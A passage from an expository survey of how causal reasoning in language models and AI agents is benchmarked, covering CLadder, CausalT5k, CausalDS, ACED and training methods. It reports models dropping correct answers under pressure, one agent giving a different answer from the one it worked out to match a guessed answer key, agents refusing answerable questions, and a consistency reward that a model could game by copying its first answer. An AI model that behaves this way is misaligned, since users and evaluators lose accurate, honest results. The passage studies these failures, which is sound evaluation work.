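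The ranking also comes from PACER's developers, who entered four versions of their method. The version in the table allows arrows only from genes known to regulate others. Another version had a Wasserstein distance of 0.150 in K562, below the sort-and-regress baseline.

### Physical test rigs

*Causal chambers as a real-world physical testbed for AI methodology* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2025) describes another way to get a known graph. The chambers are a computer-controlled wind tunnel and light tunnel, in which researchers can set components such as fans or lamps and record sensor readings. The physics is well understood, so the designers know which components affect which sensors and can confirm this by intervening. Researchers can also create a hidden confounder by withholding a variable from the method being tested.

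The chambers provide real measurements together with a reliable causal graph, a combination that neither simulations nor gene data offer. Their sensors have noise and quirks that no programmer chose. But people built these systems to be controllable and easy to understand, unlike a cell or a hospital. Success in a wind tunnel shows that a method can handle data from real instruments. It gives much less reason to expect success on patient records, where doctors may act on information that nobody wrote down.

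## Testing language models with causal questions

People also ask language models causal questions in words, such as whether a drug would help or what would have happened without it. A right answer doesn't show how the model reached it. The model may recall a fact from its training text, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. If the question comes from a well-known test, the model may have learned that questions with this wording usually have the answer "yes". It can also work through the causal structure, as in the calculation of the hospital drug's effect. Only this last method still works when the facts are new and the wording doesn't hint at the answer.

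### The "causal parrots" argument

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models only recite causal knowledge. Their argument has four steps:

1. By the causal hierarchy theorem, observational data alone can't in general answer questions about interventions.
2. Text is an unusual kind of data because it can contain causal facts. Anyone can read in an encyclopedia that higher altitude causes lower temperature, without measuring either.
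3. Training teaches a model the correlations in its text, including the correlation between a causal question and its usual answer.
4. So when a model answers a causal question correctly, it does so because the fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training error.

They make the second step precise with a "meta structural causal model", whose variables are facts about another causal model. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, probably because both depend on wealth. One causal model describes the countries, and the meta model describes knowledge about them, with the graph chocolate ← wealth → laureates as one of its variables. Anyone who observes that variable knows, without intervening on anything, that handing out chocolate wouldn't produce laureates.

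The fourth step is a conjecture. To prove it, Zečević and colleagues would have to find the meta model behind the training text, show that its facts are the answers with the lowest training loss, and show that language models give those answers. They consider the first two tasks close to impossible and test only the third.

One test had 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten variables. GPT-3 (2020) got 45% right, Luminous (2022) 50% and OPT (2022) 20%, although answering "yes" every time would have scored 75%. GPT-4 (2023) got them all right, but the questions may have been in its training data, because an earlier version of the paper describing the test was already public.

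The best evidence against the argument comes from another of their tests, which used invented words such as "quab", "blaong" and "wahrg". GPT-4 answered all six of these questions correctly, which would happen about once in 64 tries by guessing, while GPT-3 answered none correctly. No training text stated whether a quab causes a wahrg, so GPT-4 can't have recalled the fact. The fourth step would be false as stated even if GPT-4 had learned from text how to chain causes together, and a student doing causal inference also applies learned rules to new facts. One clear exception is enough to refute a claim about all correct answers, though six questions about short chains are weak evidence of any broader ability.

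The first step is also weaker than it looks, because of the reports of experiments in training text discussed earlier. And Zečević and colleagues themselves count a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional answer, wherever the knowledge came from. By that definition, even a parrot is causal about the facts it has memorised. (The theorems on robust agents likewise concern what a system can do, not how it learned to do it.)

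The argument is still useful because it predicts that a model that only repeats its training text will fail when the facts are new or contradict that text.

### Questions that block the shortcuts

Test designers use invented names so that a model has no facts to recall. They also write questions whose premises contradict common knowledge, so that a recalled fact leads to the wrong answer. Many test questions include the causal graph and the relevant numbers, so that a model needs no knowledge of the subject. A model can still match the form of the question, because inventing a noun leaves the rest of a familiar sentence unchanged. To prevent this, designers need pairs of questions with almost the same wording but different causal structures.

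Corr2Cause, a test that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, lends itself to such pairs. Each question lists which variables are correlated and which are independent, then asks whether a causal claim follows. Here are two questions in this format, assuming faithfulness and no hidden variables:

- A correlates with B, and B correlates with C. A and C are independent. Does it follow that A causes B?
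- A correlates with B, and B correlates with C. A and C are independent given B, but not otherwise. Does it follow that A causes B?

The answer to the first question is yes, because only the collider A→B←C fits. The answer to the second is no, because the fork and the reversed chain fit as well as the chain. Corr2Cause questions are about whether a claim follows, so "no" is a definite answer when the direction is open. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (Chang, 2026) nonetheless suggests that models scored badly on Corr2Cause because correlations alone don't determine the direction of an arrow.

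In the original study, GPT-4 had an F1 score of about 0.29, compared with about 0.20 for random guessing. Training on the questions raised scores sharply, but they fell again when Jin and colleagues renamed the variables or reworded the questions. These scores are from 2023 and don't indicate how current models would do.

Jin and colleagues released a second test, CLadder, in the same year. A program generates yes-or-no questions of ten types, covering all three levels of Pearl's ladder, and computes the answers from structural causal models. With the hospital's numbers, a question in this style would be:

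> Severity affects treatment and recovery, and treatment affects recovery. Among mild patients, 80% recover without treatment and 90% with it. Among severe patients, 30% recover without treatment and 50% with it. Half of all patients are severe. Will treatment increase the chance of recovery?

The adjustment formula gives 55% without treatment and 70% with it, so the answer is yes. In the original study, GPT-4 answered about 62% of questions correctly, and about 70% when the prompt led it through the steps of the calculation.

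*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that such a question supplies all the information needed to answer it. The question tests whether a model can carry out a causal calculation, but not whether the model would notice a missing confounder or choose the right variables in a dataset.

### What a high CLadder score means

Scores on CLadder have risen steeply. *CRAwDAD* (2025) reports 92.0% for DeepSeek-R1 (2025), 89.0% for OpenAI's o1 (2024) and 92.2% for o3-mini (2025) on a sample of 100 questions. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used the original program to generate 9,866 new questions and tested a series of OpenAI models, some of them with and without a reasoning phase before the answer:

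| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 55.5% | – |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 71.0% | – |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 70.6% | – |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 75.6% | – |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 84.4% | 93.5% |

A random forest, an ordinary classifier, scored 86.8% when trained on surface features such as the length of the question, the first two probabilities in it and whether it contains the word "increase". This was higher than the score of any of the language models without reasoning.

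The classifier succeeds because the program leaves patterns in the questions. In the hospital question, the first two percentages are 80 and 90, and the higher second number suggests that the answer is yes. Clarke and colleagues found that comparing the first two probabilities correctly answers nearly all of CLadder's questions about average treatment effects, including some that list seven probabilities. This comparison would give the wrong answer if treatment lowered recovery among mild patients from 80% to 70%, because overall recovery would still rise from 55% to 60%, but CLadder evidently contains few such questions. For questions about collider bias, the right answer depends only on whether the wording is "affect" or "not affect".

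Language models can learn these patterns too. Four open models scored between 52% and 64% before training on CLadder questions. All four exceeded 80% after training on 2,000 questions and 94% after 16,000. Copies of CLadder have circulated since 2023, so developers may have unintentionally trained newer commercial models on them.

Clarke and colleagues then removed information that a causal calculation needs. When they deleted the background and the description of the graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities lowered accuracy more, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes in wording could also affect the answers far more than they should. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but it was almost always wrong after the researchers cut "hard" from "hard-working".

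They conclude that the models most likely rely on superficial patterns from CLadder data. Their evidence shows convincingly that a high score can come from such patterns, but it is weaker on how the best models get theirs. Deleting the description of the graph doesn't always make a question unanswerable. In the hospital question, the recovery rates for each combination of severity and treatment give some indication of which variables affect recovery. Without the numbers, a model can still do better than chance by guessing that treatments usually help. Reasoning also raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 75% to 99% on questions about a variable's overall probability. Memorised patterns don't easily explain that gain, since they should be available to the model with or without reasoning.

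Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a test of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%. They interpret this as a failure to generalise. But GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored barely higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, although the two are 38 points apart on CLadder. When such different models all score near chance, the test's answer key or wording may be faulty, and that needs to be ruled out before accepting their interpretation. The random forest scored 79.1% on CounterBench, so this test also has shortcuts.

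### Accepting valid claims and rejecting invalid ones

A single accuracy figure may not show that a model gives the same answer to every question. On the 20 chain questions of Zečević and colleagues, always answering "yes" gets 15 right, which beats three of the four language models. Scoring valid and invalid claims separately shows the problem, because this strategy accepts 100% of the valid claims and rejects 0% of the invalid ones.

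Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalT5k*, score the two abilities separately. Their benchmark has 5,147 short cases from fields such as medicine, economics and sport. In some, the evidence supports a causal claim, for example because a lottery decided who got the treatment. Others contain a trap. For instance, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they are also more experienced. A test on 100 cases, half of each kind, gave these results:

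| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2023) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 (2025) | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | 90% | 100% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet (version unclear) | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 40% | 96% | 68% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy was 68%. A model that accepted 96% of valid claims and rejected only 40% of invalid ones would have the same accuracy, but a hospital that relied on it would adopt useless drugs, whereas relying on Haiku would lead the hospital to dismiss good trials.

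Each model was tested on only 50 valid claims, so Haiku's true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. Geng and colleagues identify the fourth model as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), but Chang reports the same figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024). None of the five models is current.

Models can also abandon correct judgements when challenged. In a test on 304 cases, the researchers told each model that it was probably wrong and asked it to think again. The same Claude Sonnet model's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 61.8% to 87.2% because it changed all of its wrong answers and only a fifth of its right ones.

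*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) used 1,000 cases from CausalT5k to test five older models: GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023), GPT-4o (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), Llama 3.3 70B (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025). Each case contains a trap, and the test puts the model under social pressure. The models' initial accuracy ranged from 33% to 52%. They recognised the trap in 77% to 91% of cases, but in about half of all cases they named the flaw but did not correct their answer.

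RAudit is a method for catching this mismatch. A second model, which doesn't know the right answer, checks whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning and sends back criticism. In the strictest version, the critic names the type of trap and the first model must write out a causal graph before it answers again. This raised accuracy by 9.7 percentage points for Llama and 8.0 for Claude, but lowered it by 2.2 for GPT-4o, which abandoned right answers more often than it corrected wrong ones. Because every case contains a trap, the test would also need to include valid claims to distinguish better judgement of evidence from greater scepticism.

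### Three levels of question about one text

Tests that compare the levels of Pearl's ladder usually ask about a different situation at each level, so a drop in accuracy may be due to the change of subject. In *METER*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask about all three levels using the same text. They wrote five-option multiple-choice questions for each of 4,145 short passages. One passage describes a patient whose blocked artery went untreated for four hours while the heart muscle was dying. The questions ask what caused the lack of blood flow, what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and whether the damage would have been less if they had found the blockage at the first screening.

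To prevent recall, Li and colleagues showed pairs of events to three language models without the passages. They kept a pair only if all three saw no inherent causal link between the events. Without worked examples in the prompt, the results were:

| | Cause in the text | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
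| GPT-5 (2025) | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-32B (2025) | 87.3% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |

Worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores to 84.7% on intervention questions and 77.5% on counterfactual questions. Newer models have come out since, so the gap may have changed.

The first level mainly tests reading, because the passage states the cause. This probably explains why the two Qwen models, one eight times the size of the other, do equally well on it. Part of the drop in scores between the first level and the others therefore comes from having to infer an answer instead of finding it in the text. But people lose only 5 points from the first level to the third, while Gemini 3 Pro loses 20, so the harder questions also expose a weakness in the models.

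Li and colleagues designed the wrong options to show what kind of weakness a model has. When Gemini 3 Flash (2025) got a first-level question wrong, it most often chose a true but irrelevant fact from the passage. About half of its wrong counterfactual answers were claims that the passage doesn't support, and another quarter contradicted the passage or the question. An unsupported claim isn't always a sign of bad causal reasoning, though, because a model may use medical knowledge from outside the passage to choose a plausible outcome that is marked wrong.

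### Counterfactual questions with no single right answer

Many counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on, have no known correct answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions, mostly from online forums, and asked six models to answer them at length.

GPT-5.4 gives each answer two scores. For the process score, it turns the answer into a graph of causal claims and checks how many of the links the answer clearly supports. For the rubric score, it rates the answer from 1 to 10 on criteria written for that question, such as whether the answer keeps to the premise and covers the main mechanisms. An answer with 7 of 10 links supported and an average rating of 6 would score 70 and 60, for a final score of 65.

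| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (2026) | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max (2025) | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that fluent stories often hide fragile causal reasoning, but the scores are less clear evidence of this than they seem. GPT-5.4 extracts the links from the answer and then judges whether the answer supports them, so a link may fail because GPT-5.4 misread the text. A false causal claim can also pass if the answer states it clearly, and Wang and colleagues accept that the process score doesn't measure whether claims are true in the real world. GPT-5.5's final score of 64.6 therefore doesn't mean that it was wrong about a third of the time.

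The choice of judge may also affect the results, especially since the judge and the top-ranked model both come from OpenAI. When Chang and Geng used GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o to judge the same responses, the rate at which Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to abandon correct answers rose from 17% to 33%.

### Training models to reason causally

Training a model to answer counterfactual questions normally requires correct answers, which are scarce. Double counterfactual consistency, a method from Lin and colleagues, avoids the need for them by having the model change a fact and then change it back, and checking that its original answer returns. Suppose a shop sells 12 apples at $2 each and takes $24. If the price were $3, it would take $36. When the model then changes the price back to $2, its answer should again be $24.

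The check measures consistency, which differs from accuracy because a model can be consistent but wrong. Lin and colleagues tried it on six small open Llama, Phi and Qwen models from 2024 and 2025. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most of the models were more accurate than consistent, which Lin and colleagues attribute to memorised answers. On questions about short computer programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate.

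But the check doesn't use the middle answer, which is the only counterfactual one. A model would pass if it answered that the shop would take $30 at the higher price and then returned to $24, or if it simply copied its first answer. This becomes a serious problem when consistency is the reward in training, as Lin and colleagues recognise, because the first answer is in the model's context when it generates the third. They found that stopping the training early was essential, and suggest generating the three answers separately where the risk is greater. They also train on the same questions they later use for testing, though without the correct answers, so improvement on those questions would not show that a model can handle new causal structures.

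Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026), in *CauSim*, generate the correct answers by simulation instead. A language model writes a structural causal model as a computer program, adding one variable at a time, and running the program answers any causal question about it. For example, let a drug Y raise a blocker Z, which shrinks a tumour X:

Z = Y + U₁
X = 10 − 2Z + U₂

If a patient had no drug (Y = 0), a blocker level (Z) of 1 and a tumour of size 9, then U₁ and U₂ must both be 1. If the same patient had received a dose of 3, Z would have been 4 and the tumour size would have been 3. Larger programs produce harder questions of the same kind. Building a large program one variable at a time makes it more reliable. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024) successfully turned a clinical scale for strokes into a program in 52 of 100 attempts with this method, compared with 20 when it wrote the whole program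 at once.

The training questions use meaningless four-letter variable names, so the model can't recall the answers. For most types of question, it must also predict every variable, not just the one of interest, so a lucky guess is less likely. Astorga and colleagues report that training on these programs improved causal reasoning on medical content the model hadn't trained on, on systems described in ordinary language, and on other researchers' benchmarks. Gradually increasing the programs' complexity helped further, particularly with larger causal models, and the trained models outperformed larger models from the same family that lacked this training. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (2025), a model with 14 billion parameters, improved on CLadder and three other benchmarks after training on a different set of causal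 problems.

The gains therefore carry over to new subjects and new wording. It is less certain that they carry over to new causal structures, because benchmarks built from the same theory tend to share phrases and patterns that a model can learn from one and use on another. When Clarke and colleagues trained four open models on 4,000 CLadder questions, the models' scores on CounterBench rose from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. The random forest scored higher still, although it has no representation of a causal graph.

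A stricter test would keep some causal structures out of training. For example, researchers could train a model only on chains and forks, then ask it about colliders, where adjusting for the middle variable creates a correlation instead of removing one. A model that had learned only that adjustment removes correlations would get these questions wrong. Clarke and colleagues also recommend comparing every language model with a simple classifier trained on the same questions, which would show how much of the language model's score could come from surface patterns.

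## Testing AI agents that collect and analyse data

Text-only tests such as CLadder supply the causal structure and the numbers along with the question. An AI agent (here, a language model that can run code and work through many steps by itself) might be given only a file of hospital records and asked whether a drug helps. It has to choose a study design, check the design's assumptions, compute the effect and estimate the uncertainty. If nothing in the file shows whether staff recorded the severity of illness before or after treatment, the agent should answer that it can't tell from the data whether the drug helps. An agent that can also run experiments has to decide which ones are worth running.

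### Grading the design separately from the number

Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis (2026), in *CausalReasoningBenchmark*, collected 174 causal questions about 139 real datasets, taken from 73 political science papers and three textbooks. For each question, a system must specify every part of its research design and then give an estimate with a standard error. All but one of the questions use one of four designs:

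- **Adjustment** for recorded characteristics is the method from the hospital example.
- **Difference-in-differences** compares the change over time in a treated group with the change in an untreated one. It assumes that both would have changed equally without the treatment.
- **Regression discontinuity** compares cases just above and just below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost an election.
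- **Instrumental variables** use something that affects the treatment but affects the outcome only through the treatment.

One instrumental-variable question is whether voting in November 2007 made people more likely to vote in January 2008. Comparing November voters with non-voters would mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. However, researchers had sent mail encouraging a random set of households to vote in November. Suppose the mail raised turnout by 10 percentage points in November and by 3 points in January. If it affected January turnout only by getting people to vote in November, the 10% of people whose behaviour it changed account for the whole 3-point rise. Voting in November therefore made these people 30 percentage points more likely to vote in January. The calculation doesn't give the effect on anyone else.

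Sawarni and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 (2026) with reasoning and a Python environment:

| Design | Questions | Right type of design | Every part right | Median error of estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | 67 | 63 (94%) | 40 (60%) | 9.7% |
| Regression discontinuity | 44 | 42 (95%) | 5 (11%) | 21.0% |
| Adjustment | 40 | 16 (40%) | 12 (30%) | 4.0% |
| Instrumental variables | 22 | 19 (86%) | 8 (36%) | 50.1% |
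| All, including one randomised trial | 174 | 141 (81%) | 66 (38%) | 13.5% |

The model's estimate fell inside the reference answer's 95% confidence interval for 145 questions, but its whole design was right for only 66. So someone who checked only the estimates would have accepted at least 79 answers whose designs were wrong by the benchmark's standard.

In 24 of the 40 adjustment questions, for example, all about the infant health data described earlier, the model treated the study as a randomised trial and adjusted for nothing, while the reference design adjusts for 25 characteristics. The median error was still only 4%, so leaving out the adjustment evidently did little harm in many of these cases. In the hospital example, the same mistake would reverse the sign of the effect. Sawarni and colleagues think the word "assignment" in the questions misled the model. It may also have recognised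 the dataset, which comes from a trial, and overlooked that the benchmark version is no longer randomised.

Terminology partly explains the low share of fully correct designs. In 28 regression discontinuity questions, the model called the effect at the cutoff a "local average treatment effect", as many economists do, but the reference answer uses "conditional average treatment effect". Accepting the model's label would raise the share of fully correct designs to at most 54%. The model also made more serious errors, such as leaving out necessary control variables (42 cases) and overlooking an available instrument.

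### Published studies as the answer key

*InterveneBench* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests only study design. A model receives the background, policy and aim of a published social science study, but no dataset or causal graph. It proposes a method, variables, comparison groups and assumptions, and gets partial credit for each part that matches the published design. The benchmark covers 744 studies, and the main test uses 74 from 2025.

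GPT-5.1 (2025) had the highest overall score, 0.578 out of 1, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) at 0.544 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) at 0.539. GPT-5.1 matched the published method only 49.3% of the time. A program that always proposed difference-in-differences, which 42 of the 74 studies used, would have matched 57% of the time, more than any of the models did on its own. These models are older than most of the agents in the tests below.

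A mismatch with the reference answer doesn't prove that a design is bad, because researchers can often study a policy in several valid ways. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that their single reference answers have this problem. Published designs can also be wrong, so Sawarni and colleagues chose papers with a clear and defensible strategy. This choice excludes the doubtful cases in which a good analyst would object to the published design.

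The models' training data may also have included the answers. Shi and colleagues use papers from 2025 to reduce this risk, but economists often circulate drafts years before publication, and the training data of a model trained in 2026 could include the final versions too. High scores would then be hard to interpret, since a model could reproduce the design of a famous study without being able to design a new one.

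Free-text designs also need a grader that can recognise equivalent answers. Shi and colleagues use a language model and report that its scores are stable when they reword the answers, but it can still consistently give conventional designs higher scores. Sawarni and colleagues use a program that compares each field with the reference, which is more predictable but led to the dispute over labels.

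Shi and colleagues also report that their system STRIDES, which divides the work among seven agents, raised GPT-5.1's score to 0.665. They describe the grader in one place as separate from STRIDES and in another as part of a feedback loop that improves it. If STRIDES received any feedback based on the reference answers, the gain would overstate how well it designs new studies.

### A generated exam for five abilities

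Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, avoid published answers by generating every problem:

1. A program draws a causal graph.
2. A language model names the variables and writes a story about them, and automated audits check the names and the story against the graph.
3. The program generates data from equations that fit the graph.
4. In harder versions, it replaces some variables with several noisy measurements and gives the true values for only a small subset of rows.

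The hidden equations provide exact answers, so grading doesn't require a language model. The benchmark tests five abilities: reasoning about the causal structure, analysing data, estimating uncertainty, declining to answer when the data can't determine the effect, and using tools and code.

Leban and colleagues gave twelve agents a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks and a hard one of 200, three times each. In the table, lower overall scores and numeric errors are better. "Correct abstention" is the share of questions that an agent was right to decline, out of all those it declined or should have declined.

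| Agent | Overall, realistic | Overall, hard | Answerable questions right, realistic | Correct abstention, realistic | Median numeric error, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21 | 0.73 | 96.3% | 95.8% | 0.16 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 96.4% | 45.8% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.28 | 0.96 | 96.3% | 59.2% | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.28 | 0.64 | 98.0% | 48.0% | 0.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 82.5% | 52.1% | 0.13 |
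| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 96.3% | 34.4% | 0.22 |
| K2-MoVA 36B-A4B | 0.30 | 0.97 | 98.0% | 47.9% | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35 | 1.14 | 100% | 60.4% | 0.28 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 54.6% | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.39 | 1.34 | 89.8% | 41.2% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 1.42 | 88.9% | 72.5% | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.66 | 1.59 | 88.5% | 29.1% | 1.02 |

(The third and fourth columns of results leave out questions with a numeric answer, unless the agent declined or should have declined them. Claude Fable 5.1's results on the realistic exam include refusals by its provider's safety system.)

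Almost every agent could reconstruct the causal graph from the story, but they differed much more in how well they judged whether the graph and data determine an effect. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered every answerable question in the table's third column of results, but handled only 60% of the abstention cases correctly. GPT-5.5 had the third-highest pass rate on the realistic exam but came eleventh overall because its estimates and intervals were poor. When Leban and colleagues resampled the realistic exam's tasks, GPT-6 Astra reliably came first, but the order of the next six agents was uncertain.

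GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate on the hard exam too, but came fourth because of its uncertainty estimates. For a 95% interval, the benchmark adds the interval's width to 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value, then scales the result. If the true effect is 1, an interval from 0.7 to 0.9 has a width of 0.2 and misses by 0.1, so its unscaled score is 4.2, where lower is better. An interval from 0.5 to 1.1 has the same midpoint but scores 0.6 because it contains the true effect.

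All the agents were overconfident. Across both exams, only 39% of their 95% intervals for causal effects contained the true value. In 72% of the misses, the estimate was close to the truth but the interval was too narrow, and it would typically have had to be 2.7 times as wide to contain the true value. A hospital that relied on such intervals would often treat an uncertain benefit as established.

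Tool use had a larger effect on token use than on correctness. GPT-6 Astra usually wrote a single script and used about 16,000 tokens per task on the hard exam, while GLM 5.3 used about a million and ranked first.

### Questions the data cannot answer

In one generated story about irrigation and soil erosion, farmers irrigate only if they receive a large enough subsidy and their subsoil lets water through. The subsoil, which nobody has measured, also affects erosion. The task is to identify which variables an analyst must not adjust for when estimating the average effect of irrigation on erosion. The right answer is that the data can't determine that effect.

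Many agents answered that the effect could still be determined, because the subsidy is a valid instrument. But farms with impermeable subsoil never irrigate, whatever the subsidy, so the data cannot show how irrigation would affect them. The instrument can give at most the effect on farms that respond to the subsidy. Claude Opus 4.8 made up for the missing information by assuming a linear effect, which nothing in the story supports. Kimi K2.6 worked out the right answer but gave a different one, because it guessed that the question came from a course with a simpler answer key.

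In 59% of reasoning failures across all twelve agents and both exams, the agent answered a question that can't be answered from the data, mostly in problems that included an instrumental variable. In another 19%, the agent refused to answer a question that the data was sufficient to answer. These questions often involved a hidden confounder and an effect that runs entirely through a measured intermediate variable. For example, suppose smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and a hidden trait directly affects smoking and cancer but not tar. An analyst can then use front-door adjustment, which means estimating the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, adjusting the second estimate for smoking, and combining the two.

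Making the models more cautious would correct one kind of failure and worsen the other. On the hard exam, GPT-5.5 passed 82% of the questions about instruments but only 16% of those that called for front-door adjustment. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less cautious and passed 30% of the instrument questions and 61% of the front-door questions. GPT-6 Astra passed 100% and 87%, so it was not simply declining whenever a question involved a hidden confounder.

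Benchmarks made from published studies can hardly test whether an agent declines problems it can't answer. In the real studies that Leban and colleagues used to set the mix of problems, 99.6% of the effects were identifiable, since researchers rarely publish a question they could not answer. An agent that never declined would look almost perfect. Leban and colleagues therefore chose the number of unanswerable problems by hand, including 16 among the 100 realistic tasks and 56 among the 200 hard ones. These proportions don't show how often a working analyst meets such a problem.

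The benchmark also gives no credit for a useful partial answer. A government deciding whether to raise the irrigation subsidy mainly needs to know about the farms that would respond to it. An agent that estimated the effect for those farms and clearly stated the estimate's limits would help the government more than one that declined to answer, but it would get no credit if the task asked for the average over all farms.

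### Choosing which experiments to run

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for agents that must collect their own evidence. In its main part, ACED-Repair, the output of a simulated system such as a greenhouse or data centre has fallen. The agent can take measurements or change any of about 25 controls, with a budget of 15 experiments on 400 units each. It then recommends a fix and explains the cause.

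The simulator applies the recommended fix and measures its effect on the system's true objective, which the agent never sees. The fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the improvement from the best known fix. A separate check covers the explanation, including which correlated signals are misleading and which way each important control works. Chen and colleagues accept an answer only if both the fix and the explanation pass.

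Twelve models attempted the same 54 problems. GPT-6 Astra's answers were acceptable in 43% of them on average over three runs, GPT-6.1 Sol's in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5's in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each investigation got, shown here for the first run of selected models:

| Model | Tested a relevant control alone | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a working fix | Recommended a working fix | Also explained it |
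|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 89% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 87% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67% | 59% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 54% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| All twelve | 55% | 49% | 20% | 20% | 11% |

Agents that tried a working fix recommended it 95% of the time, so their main weakness was gathering evidence rather than acting on it. The GPT-6 models usually found the right controls but often missed the right dose or a necessary second control. Claude Opus 5.5 more often failed to test a control in the helpful direction, an easy mistake when confounding reverses the correlation in the records. None of the three leading models fixed more than 6% of the problems with two independent causes, or of those that needed different treatment for a subgroup.

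Part of the difficulty was keeping track of results. An agent saw only its latest result and its own notes, although it could run code on the stored data. Providing the full conversation history raised GPT-6 Astra's acceptance rate from 41% to 56% but did not change GPT-6.1 Sol's. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% in its three runs, so a single run on so few problems is unreliable.

The other part of the benchmark, ACED-Query, gives agents a causal question and four turns to answer it. The models ranked differently on this part, with Claude Opus 5.5 reaching 94% on the main tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro 90%, and GPT-6 Astra between 41% and 77% depending on the software that managed its steps. Agents failed to use evidence more often here than in the repair tasks. In tests without a turn limit, a third of the failed attempts had produced strong evidence for the right answer. A language model judged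 which evidence was strong, and it agreed with a human on 85% of a sample.

### Does a good decision need an accurate causal picture?

In ACED-Repair, a simple program fixed about 51% of the problems, almost as many as the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, which fixed 53%. The program ranks the controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them one after another, although it had the advantage of keeping all its data in memory. It has no causal model of the system and can't explain its fixes well. The agents often lacked a causal model too, since only 55% of the working fixes they ran came with a correct causal explanation.

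That may not matter to a greenhouse manager who can test a fix before using it. Similarly, a randomised trial can show that a drug helps before anyone knows how.

A wrong explanation matters more when conditions change. If the manager's fix works by compensating for a blocked pipe, but the agent attributes the problem to the soil, nobody will know to reverse the fix when someone clears the pipe. Richens and Everitt's theorem about robust agents is a general version of this point.

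When nobody can run the experiment, a textbook method depends on facts about the domain that the calculation can't check, such as when hospital staff recorded how severe a patient's illness was. The agent needs to know the order of events and whether anything unrecorded influenced the doctors' decisions, but it doesn't need to know how the disease works. Anyone who wants to rely on an agent's decision should therefore check whether it found out the facts its method depends on.

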